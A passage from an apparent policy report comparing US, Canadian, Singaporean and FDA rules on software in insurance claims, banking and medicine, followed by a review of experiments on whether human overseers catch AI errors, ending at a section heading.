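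A doctor who denies claims quickly still has the right licence, so whether the denials are lawful depends on what it means to "make" a decision. Drozd's ruling helps because the California statute he applied predates SB 1120 and specifies only who may refuse care, not how closely that person must review the claim. He still found that the facts the patients alleged would violate it. Another judge could read a similar statute more literally, and insurers in other states will surely argue for that reading.

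**The clinician must use independent judgement.** Utah's new law requires anyone who denies care on medical grounds to exercise independent medical judgement and forbids them to rely solely on "recommendations from any other source". Arizona has a similar rule, which also requires a medical director to review each denial individually. These laws cover a nurse's note or a manager's instruction as well as software. A doctor who takes 1.2 seconds doesn't meet the requirement, because nobody can form a medical judgement that quickly. It is harder to tell whether a slower doctor who agrees with the software every time is using independent judgement, as with the underwriter whose results matched the score in 97 cases out of 100.

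**The clinician must examine the record.** Washington, like California, lists three things for the reviewer to consider: the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Nobody can read a doctor's letter and a medical history in about a second, so a denial made that quickly would by itself prove a violation. A violation would be harder to prove if the reviewer opened each file for forty seconds, but the insurer's computer logs would at least record which documents she opened.

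Neither California nor Washington settles whether reading an AI-written summary counts as reviewing the patient's history. A summary can leave out the decisive fact, so the safer interpretation is that a clinician must read at least the treating doctor's recommendation itself before refusing care.

The federal rules for Medicare Advantage resemble California's but divide the duties differently. Since 2024, plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes, among other things. A clinician with suitable expertise must also review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, has told plans that an algorithm does not comply if it bases decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. The Petrie-Flom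 Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) describes California's SB 1120 as aligned with this guidance.

Under federal law, the plan must consider the record, and a clinician must review the denial. A plan could argue that its software considered the record and its doctor reviewed the software's answer. California makes that argument much harder by requiring the same person to do both.

### Novak's claim in California

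If Novak lived in Sacramento and had a private plan covered by SB 1120, the insurer's denial of her claim would be unlawful no matter how long the handler had spent on it, because the handler was not a licensed clinician. A doctor deciding the claim instead would have to consider the surgeon's recommendation, which was in the unopened letter.

The patient could still lose. The insurer might say that living on a fourth floor without a lift is not a clinical circumstance, and the law requires the reviewing doctor only to consider the surgeon's recommendation. But the refusal sent to her surgeon would have to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. For a patient who needs the clinic next week, this may be the most useful requirement in the statute, because the surgeon could ring that person the next morning and explain about the stairs.

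Other states put less emphasis on who the reviewer is. In Washington, patients and their doctors are told the credentials and specialty of the clinician who refused a request, while in Iowa only the requesting provider gets a statement of the reviewer's qualifications, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Washington's insurers must also report each year the percentage of their prior authorisation refusals that were made with the help of AI. Georgia's law does not explicitly require that patients or providers be told anything about AI.

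Whether a law applies also depends on how it defines the software. SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna would gain little in California by showing that PxDx isn't an algorithm. Nebraska's rule covers AI-based algorithms, so a process that only matched billing codes against a fixed list might fall outside it, even if it denied the same claims as an AI-based algorithm.

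### Why a machine may approve

Most of these laws let software approve care without human involvement. An earlier version of SB 1120 required a licensed physician to supervise AI-based decisions to approve, modify or deny care, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The natural reading of the final act is that software may approve care on its own. The act still says that only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", which would include approvals if read alone, but that clause refers back to a rule that covers only denials and modifications, and a neighbouring provision lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests.

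The rules treat refusals and approvals differently mainly because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment when she needs it, whereas a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. Insurers already have a financial reason to look for wrong approvals, so the state doesn't need to require it. Automatic approval also helps patients, who get an answer at once instead of waiting for a doctor to confirm an undisputed claim.

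Approving a claim can also be the wrong decision. A patient can be harmed by an operation she didn't need, and customers eventually pay for unnecessary care through their premiums. But the treating doctor has already recommended the treatment, so at least one clinician supports an approval. If software refused the claim, it would overrule that doctor without any clinician having agreed.

In practice, an approval can include a partial denial. If a surgeon asks for 21 days in a clinic and the software approves nine, the insurer could record the request as approved. Lokken's family would not have considered his 19 days an approval. A law that mentioned only denials would leave insurers free to let software shorten stays. California's law addresses this by forbidding software to "modify" care, and Iowa's by covering downgrades.

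Automatic approval also changes what the doctor sees. If software approves 850 of every 1,000 requests, she receives the other 150 and knows that the software did not approve them. She may start by assuming they are weak, even if 100 of them are sound. An insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, much as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for fraud checks.

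### Speed against individual judgement

Insurers' first argument for automation is the number of decisions they have to make. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, or close to two per member. California requires insurers to decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, once they have the information they need. If clinicians spent ten minutes on each of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023, they would need more than 530,000 hours. Software can approve most patients' requests quickly and leave clinicians more time for the difficult ones.

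The argument that software is more consistent than doctors is also fair. Two doctors can read the same file differently, and so can one doctor at different times of day. Software applies the same criteria to everyone, and an auditor can test those criteria. But software also repeats its mistakes across claims. A tired doctor might overlook one surgeon's letter, while the system that scored Novak's claim missed every scanned letter it received.

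Insurers have the strongest case for refusing claims without a doctor when the refusal needs no medical judgement. One of the Cigna plaintiffs had a claim refused because the procedure code was "missing or invalid", and few people would want a doctor to review that. SB 1120 doesn't cover such refusals because they don't concern medical necessity, which gives insurers a reason to describe medical refusals as clerical. A refusal that depends on which treatments suit which illnesses is a medical decision, even if it is made by comparing billing codes. PxDx could look clerical because it works this way, but a Cigna medical officer told the court that its refusal letters cite the company's clinical coverage policy.

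Doctors and patients' groups argue that no set of criteria fully describes a patient. Supporters of SB 1120 quoted by the California State Senate say that an algorithm doesn't fully understand a patient's history and needs, and that AI should never replace a trained physician's expertise and compassion. The California Medical Association accepts AI as a useful tool but opposes letting it make the final decision (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024).

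The argument that AI systems don't understand medical records will weaken as they get better at reading them. The treating doctor will still have met the patient, while the software has only the file. But the insurer's reviewing doctor hasn't met the patient either, and she works for a company that saves money when she refuses a claim. Her licence doesn't remove that conflict of interest. Her individual judgement protects patients only if she has time to exercise it and loses nothing by disagreeing, so the UnitedHealth plaintiffs had good reason to ask for pay records.

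The best arguments on both sides are compatible, as long as the insurer lets its clinicians spend the time saved by automatic approval on requests that might be denied.

### Home and car claims

A New Jersey bill, A5494, would extend the idea beyond health insurance. Insurers could not use AI to make the final decision to deny homeowner, car or flood claims, and each violation could cost up to $5,000, according to *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026). The bill was still a proposal in September 2026.

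A person would have to make the final decision to deny a claim, but AI could help. This requirement resembles the weaker health laws, and a claims handler who confirmed fifty denials a minute might satisfy it. Home and car insurance also have no obvious counterpart to the licensed physician. Legislators could still adopt the health laws' duty to examine the record. For a flooded kitchen, that would mean looking at the photographs, the repair estimate and the owner's written account of how the water got in.

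The fine would matter most when an insurer denies many claims. An insurer might not worry about $5,000 for one denied roof claim, but 2,000 automated denials could cost it $10 million if a court counted each as a separate violation.

### Federal law above the states

Federal law prevents state laws on claim denials from protecting many patients. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage replace state laws about those plans, except laws on licensing and insurers' solvency, which is why most of the legal claims against UnitedHealth failed. DLA Piper (2025) sees the ruling as part of a trend of courts closely examining the limits of this rule, but the surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's own promises. An insurer that stopped promising that physicians will make its decisions could avoid a similar lawsuit, though it would still have to follow the federal rules.

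Many other Americans get health insurance through an employer, and a federal law called ERISA governs those plans. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefits, except those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's rule on who may refuse care falls within this exception. He reasoned that the rule changes the bargain between insurers and customers, because a customer can no longer accept decisions by unlicensed reviewers in exchange for a lower premium. State insurance laws generally don't apply to the plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, because ERISA doesn't let states treat such plans as insurance.

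The federal government has also begun to act against state AI laws in general. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks a "minimally burdensome" national framework and calls for challenges to conflicting state laws, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to bring them, as Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports. The order doesn't itself override state statutes, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. States have adopted 280 of the more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in 2026, and all seven new health insurance laws came after the order.

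Laws on refusals are probably better protected from federal challenge than most state AI laws. States have long regulated insurance, and under a 1945 federal law, an act of Congress doesn't normally override state insurance laws unless it specifically concerns insurance. A state law's wording may also help. New York's law requires a clinical peer for every refusal and never mentions AI, so a task force looking for AI laws would find little in it to challenge. Legislators who want a rule to last could likewise specify what the clinician must do, whatever software the insurer uses.

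## How do rules for banking, medicine and government compare?

American states could leave decisions to refuse treatment to doctors because medicine is a licensed profession. Banking has no equivalent, and banks make too many decisions for anyone to read each file, so bank supervisors want experts to check the model instead. Canada's federal government combines the two approaches and requires an official to decide when the stakes are high.

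### Effective challenge in American banks

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on banks' models for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced it with new guidance, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept its best-known idea, effective challenge, in which experts critically analyse a model and get it changed where necessary. The experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence to get changes made.

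Suppose a bank is about to launch a model that scores small-business loans. An employee who validates models notices that the developers used only data from years of low interest rates, and she asks the bank to limit the model to small loans until the developers have tested it on data from other years. She has the expertise to see the problem, and she is independent if her bonus doesn't depend on the lending department. But if the head of lending can launch the model unchanged despite her report, she lacks influence, and her review isn't an effective challenge.

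A model validator can do this work without seeing any loan applications. Validation covers the model's design, data and assumptions, and how its predictions compare with what later happened. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank can't wait, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The loan officers who use the model should understand its limitations and report what they notice, but nothing in the Federal Reserve's guidance calls for them to check individual scores.

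The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications has to work out its own controls.

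### Canada and Singapore include insurers

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) takes a similar approach in its *Guideline E-23*, effective 1 May 2027. The 2017 version was for deposit-taking institutions, but OSFI has extended the new one to every federally regulated financial institution, including life, property and casualty insurers. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline covers traditional actuarial models as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its pricing formula is too simple to be AI.

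OSFI separates the people who build a model from those who review it, and gives the decision to a model approver, often a committee. The institution rates each model's risk, taking into account its complexity, its autonomy and its effect on customers. Models with higher ratings get more intensive reviews and a more senior approver. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them. For Vera Novak's insurer, that could mean approving a system that can't read scanned letters, provided a person reads them.

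OSFI lists "excessive overrides" among the reasons for retiring a model. This sensibly treats staff's rejections of the output as information about the model, but an insurer can only use that information if it counts the overrides. OSFI's minimum record for a model with more than negligible risk has 17 items, including the model's owner and the date of its next review, but not the number of overrides.

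The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Under the guidelines, which apply to all financial institutions, boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear accountability (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). An institution is also accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for it (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*).

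The MAS guidelines' expectations about oversight structures and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those about controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. The November 2025 draft included human oversight of individual systems among the life-cycle controls, according to Baker McKenzie. If MAS kept that arrangement, a Singapore insurer's board must take charge of AI a year before the company needs working controls on how its staff oversee each system.

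MAS proposed in the draft that institutions judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Underwriting was among the uses that would face stricter standards, including for human oversight, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. Reliance is a useful criterion because it can differ between two insurers with the same software. An insurer whose handlers see the score only after reaching their own view relies on the software much less than Novak's insurer does.

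Complexity was more controversial. The trade association ASIFMA (2026), which represents banks and asset managers in Asia, told MAS that complexity is an unreliable measure of risk, which comes from how a firm uses AI and what happens if the AI fails. Novak's case supports this, since a very simple program that skipped scanned attachments would have done the same damage. But complexity can make a fault harder to find, so it is a fair reason for more testing even if it is a poor guide to the harm.

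Some financial regulators now doubt that checking individual outputs is adequate for generative AI. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, the trade publication Risk.net reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, think it is more important for someone to stay accountable for the whole process. Tan reports that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents.

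### Software a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the person who uses the software. Congress wrote the test into law in 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so escapes the FDA's rules for devices, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
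- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The last condition is the most relevant to oversight. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it has performed in tests. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected information about the patient.

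Suppose Novak's hospital used such software to plan her discharge, and the software recommended outpatient therapy. Her surgeon would see that the recommendation was based on her age, her walking distance and the lack of complications, and that the software had no information about her home. That warning, which Novak's claims handler did not have, would let him add what he knew about the stairs.

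The FDA says that a professional who must act at once has no time to review a software recommendation independently. It therefore treats an alarm that predicts a life-threatening event in the next few minutes as a device, however clearly the prediction is explained, and can require evidence that the alarm works.

The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation rather than a list of options was generally a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A good argument for the change is that adding bad options to a list doesn't help a doctor think. But a single answer is easier to accept without thinking, and more software can now reach doctors without FDA review.

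The test depends on what the software is intended to let a professional do, and the FDA doesn't check whether she does it. A hospital could buy software that provides perfect explanations, and its doctors might never read them. Medicine has other safeguards against this, because the doctor remains responsible for the treatment and can be sued or lose her licence.

### Decisions an official must make

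Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets out when federal departments may use software to make decisions. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the government's administration, introduced it in 2019 and amended it in June 2025. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or only help an official make them, so having an official make the final decision doesn't exempt a system.

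Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which puts the system at one of four levels. The effects on people are slight, brief and reversible at level I, moderate at level II, serious and difficult to reverse at level III, and very serious and irreversible at level IV. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

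The level therefore determines whether an applicant gets a human decision-maker. The questionnaire produces an impact score as a percentage of the maximum, and level III starts just above 50 per cent. If the department scores at least 80 per cent on its measures to reduce the risk, it may deduct 15 per cent from the impact score. A system with a score of 54 would then drop to about 46, which is level II. Good consultation and data management could thus remove the requirement for a person to decide, even though the decision would matter just as much to the applicant.

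Departments must tell people that they use such a system, explain its decisions and describe any way to challenge the result. They must also publish the completed assessment, so a journalist or an applicant's lawyer can question the score. The directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute, but people can usually ask a court to review a federal decision under ordinary administrative law.

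Some government departments let software approve applications but keep people involved in refusals. Canada's immigration department, for example, has used software to approve the eligibility part of routine visitor visa applications, while officers make the refusals. Most of the American laws on health insurance claims divide the work in a similar way.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who oversees | Case or model | What triggers stricter oversight | What the affected person can demand under it |
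|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Independent experts | Model | The model's importance to the bank and its inherent risk | Nothing |
| OSFI E-23 | An independent reviewer and an approver | Model | Risk rating, including autonomy and effect on customers | Nothing |
| MAS guidelines | Board, senior managers and staff | Mainly the system and its use | In the draft, impact, complexity and reliance | No individual right to a new decision |
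| FDA test | The health professional, or the FDA if the software is a device | Case, or the software itself | Images and signals, urgency, or a basis the professional can't review | Nothing |
| Canada's directive | The department, and an official at levels III and IV | Both | Impact level | Notice, an explanation and information about recourse |

A refused customer may have rights under other rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles American borrowers to the specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. In Singapore, principles that MAS published in 2018 recommend that firms let people appeal AI-driven decisions and ask for a review. A patient can question her doctor, refuse the treatment or get a second opinion.

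### Harm, speed and professions

The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are mostly losses and mistakes at the bank. A bank can add up such losses across its portfolio. If a better model prevents $9 million of bad loans and causes $2 million of new ones, the bank is better off overall, and checking the model is a sensible way to achieve that. A doctor can't offset one patient's unnecessary amputation against another's successful treatment, so someone has to consider each patient. Governments have a further reason to look at individual cases, because an applicant who is refused a residence permit can't apply to a competing government.

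The speed of a decision also limits how much a person can oversee it. Suppose a bank screens three million card payments a day for fraud. If employees spent ten seconds on each, the bank would need more than a thousand full-time employees for the task, and customers would have to wait at the till. Most medical treatment and government decisions allow minutes or weeks for review. When there isn't time, as with the FDA's emergency alarms, a person has to do the checking earlier.

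Regulators can rely on members of a licensed profession. The FDA can let a doctor judge an AI recommendation because other institutions have trained and examined her and can discipline her. Loan officers have no comparable licence, so banking rules try to create independence inside the company through separate reporting lines and committees. Government officials usually have no professional licence for their decisions either, but the law authorises them to decide and courts can review how they use that authority.

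These reasons don't explain everything. A mortgage refusal can change someone's life, and mortgages take weeks to process, so banks would have time for a person to review most refusals. Model risk guidance doesn't call for this, probably mainly because its purpose is to keep banks financially sound.

### What would work in insurance

Effective challenge suits insurers well, and Canadian insurers will soon have to show OSFI that they do something similar. An independent expert who tested the claims system with realistic files, including scanned letters, could have found the fault before Novak had her operation. The expert would need the authority to delay the launch.

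Banking's idea of harm doesn't fit insurance claims well. An insurer that wrongly refuses Novak's claim saves €6,300, so a model that often makes this mistake may look successful in the accounts. Comparing predictions with outcomes may not reveal the problem either. A lender learns which borrowers fail to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, an insurer knows the cost of the claims it pays, but not which refusals were wrong, unless it audits a sample of files. OSFI includes customer impact in the risk rating, which gives Canadian insurers a reason to do these audits.

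The FDA's condition about independent review would help claims handlers, particularly the warning about missing information. It works less well for pricing, because an underwriter can check why Jonas Berg takes a beta blocker but can't tell from his file whether his chance of dying in the next twenty years is 4 or 5 per cent. For that she depends on people who have tested the model across thousands of customers.

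But insurers shouldn't get the exemption that goes with the FDA's test. A claims system needs independent testing even if it gives reasons for its decisions. Leaving software unexamined because a professional can review its advice makes sense only if the professional is trained to do so and answers to someone other than the software's owner. Most claims handlers have no professional licence that could be revoked, and their employer benefits when a claim is refused.

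Canada's levels would be easy to adapt to insurance, because they depend on how serious and how reversible the effects of a decision are. An insurer could let software settle an €80 claim for a delayed suitcase and require a person to decide on rehabilitation after surgery. The insurer should leave out the deduction for good risk management. It should also specify how the person must decide, because otherwise a click would count as a human decision.

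The directive's openness is harder to transfer to insurance. Departments publish their assessments because they answer to the public, whereas an insurer would call the same document a trade secret. A supervisor could still collect the assessments and publish the levels, which would show whether one insurer treated a type of decision as routine when its competitors considered it serious.

Novak depends on one insurer for her claim as completely as a benefit applicant depends on the state, because she can't ask a second insurer to pay for rehabilitation after a hip operation she has already had. She therefore has at least as strong a case for an explanation and a fresh decision. Insurers may object that their customers, unlike applicants to a government, can go elsewhere. That argument is reasonable for underwriting but not for a claim like hers, since someone refused cover by one home insurer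 can try another, at least if the others don't buy the same score.

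## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors?

Rules that give a person the final decision assume that she will overrule the system when it is wrong and accept its output when it is right. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on recruiters, bankers and radiologists. Participants caught some errors, but in one of the clearest tests they caught far fewer than they had without the system. Several groups also rejected a lot of good advice from the system.

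### Recruiters and bankers

In January 2025 the European Commission's research service published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a large test of human oversight by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each.

The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. Recruiters had to hire people who had done many sums, and bankers had to lend to people who had repaid well. Each recruiter's or banker's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

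*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, describes two kinds of AI that advised participants. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and a third group worked without AI.

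Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

That small influence still changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German participants kept their bias against Italians. Italians did worse with the generic AI. The conference paper also finds that the generic AI turned the bias against men into one against women. The detailed results in the full report show a more limited change, with the bias against men shrinking overall and reversing among male participants.

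The AI didn't help participants choose better applicants either. With the generic AI, bankers got back about 110 points on a loan of 100, but would have got 120 by always following its advice. Recruiters hired people who solved about 60 sums, while the people the AI chose solved 65. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers did not test the AI on applicants outside its training data.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants often overrode the AI but couldn't tell which recommendations they should override. A claims desk that rejected 40 per cent of its system's outputs would look independent but could have the same problem.

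The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they criticised the choice of applicant characteristics. That criticism had some merit, because real recruiters know more about a candidate than the six facts shown in the study.

### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

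An early experiment found the opposite problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
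|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare correct advice with incorrect advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

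Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme examine 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Half of the readers had at least 14 years' experience. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71 per cent of these when working alone but only 39 per cent with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on these cases less often when they had the AI.

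When the readers worked with the AI, they still found about two in five of the cancers it missed, but by themselves they could find nearly twice as many.

False alarms had a different effect. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI, up from 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advised vendors to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. More marks on the screen also slowed readers down, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

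If claims handlers behave similarly, they are more likely to miss a problem the system doesn't flag than to accept one it flags wrongly. Insurers therefore have another reason to warn handlers about unread documents, such as the letter from Vera Novak's surgeon, as well as telling them to be sceptical of scores.

Experience helps, but the studies differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent, while very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. But the NHS readers were experienced too, and the AI's misses affected them badly.

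Some of the laboratory evidence probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found the bias with studies that didn't. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which bankers had the final say over AI investment advice. Contrary to critics' fears, the bankers did not override the advice inefficiently.

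### Claims handlers and underwriters

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on insurance claims handlers. Becker's *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* quotes the researchers as saying that no studies have compared denials, or wrongful denials, in reviews with and without AI. Insurers also haven't shared how long their staff spend on the cases they deny.

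*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) compared an AI system's answers with experts' answers on 500 underwriting cases. This test measures the system's accuracy, not whether an underwriter would notice its mistakes, though the paper names over-reliance by underwriters as a risk.

TechSpot reports that 98 per cent of claims adjusters' reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor that mentioned AI were negative, often because staff had to fix the tools' errors. Adjusters therefore notice some mistakes, but the reviews can't show how many they miss. The reviews may also overstate dissatisfaction, because people who are content with their software have little reason to mention it.

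According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, both human reviewers and older algorithms make frequent errors in processing claims. A fair test of human oversight would therefore compare the software alone, reviewers alone, and reviewers who see the software's output.

Until somebody runs that test, the radiology results are a reasonable warning for insurers, but the percentages won't apply to insurance. A claims handler may have an advantage over a radiologist because she can phone the patient and get information the software doesn't have. But she rarely finds out which of her refusals were wrong, so she has little chance to learn when to distrust the score.

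### Green's and Elish's objections

In 2022, Ben Green argued that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame. Wilson and colleagues quote his view that these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, Green argues, the policies do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

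The experiments only partly support Green's first point, since overseers do catch some errors. His conclusion can still hold, because it requires only that the agency overestimate how many they catch. Suppose an insurer buys a system that gets 6 per cent of claims wrong, and assumes that its handlers will correct nine errors in ten, leaving a final error rate of 0.6 per cent. If the handlers catch only four in ten, the rate is 3.6 per cent, even if they never change a correct decision to a wrong one. The insurer might not have bought the system if it had expected that rate.

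The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Novak's insurer could announce that a handler had failed to open a letter, send her on a training course and leave the software unchanged.

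Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger: badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. In the NHS experiment, the same readers missed more cancers with the AI than without it. Blaming them seems even less fair because they did not choose to be careless, and a hospital introducing such a product could expect this effect in advance.

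Elish's argument is not an excuse for a handler who knowingly ignores an attachment. But if most handlers on a desk make the same mistake, disciplining one of them is unlikely to fix it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green and Elish described bad oversight, and that companies can improve it. That reply depends on how well the improvements work, and researchers have now tested several of them.

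### What improved oversight in tests

Many people recommend that overseers reach their own view before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports a 2026 test of this by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1 per cent of the altered cases. When they judged first, they still changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 33.9 per cent.

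So a first judgement offers little protection if the same person can revise it a moment later, though it does leave a record that someone else can use. In the ScreenTrustCAD breast screening trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, this halved the independent human readings without reducing the number of cancers found, but 38 per cent more cases went to arbitration, where readers settle disagreements. An insurer could similarly have handlers decide without seeing the score, then send cases where the handler and the score disagree to a colleague. That would take more staff time than letting handlers revise their own decisions.

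Revising a first judgement can help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images and then saw the AI's view. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback would improve accuracy overall if the AI was right more than about 26 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by twice as much as that of the whole group.

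Pesapane's team also gave the radiologists heatmaps of the areas the AI had relied on. The share of altered cases in which they followed wrong advice fell from 36.1 to 17.8 per cent when they saw the advice first, and from 33.9 to 17.2 per cent when they made their own judgement first. The least experienced radiologists improved most. But there were only six radiologists, and because they used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, practice may explain part of the improvement.

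Written explanations helped less in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from November. Participants accepted correct advice more often with explanations (74.6 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent), but explanations made no real difference to how often they overrode wrong advice (37.7 per cent with explanations, 40.0 per cent without). A heatmap may work better because a radiologist can compare it with the image.

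**Warnings about accuracy.** In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. They reasoned significantly better than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. An insurer could adopt this fairly easily, but it would then rely on the other models to detect what the first one missed. In Novak's case, the light would have been green if the other models had worked from the same incomplete file.

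There is less evidence on the effect of training alone. All 72 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had received AI training, so the trial couldn't measure the training's effect, though the results show that it left room for improvement. Pesapane's team recommends teaching radiologists about common AI failures but did not test this.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, so making an override as quick as an approval is an easy improvement. Paying people for accuracy is less certain to work. The recruiters and bankers in the Commission's study earned more if they chose well, but they still did worse than the AI whose advice they ignored.

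All these measures can overcorrect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that overseers who learn to distrust AI may discount it systematically, replacing one bias with another. The paper adds that too much correction may serve the aim of reducing risk better than too little. That seems right for refusals of treatment, where a mistaken override costs the insurer money, but it is wrong for cancer scans, where a patient can die if an overseer rejects a correct warning.

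### When the system is more accurate than its reviewer

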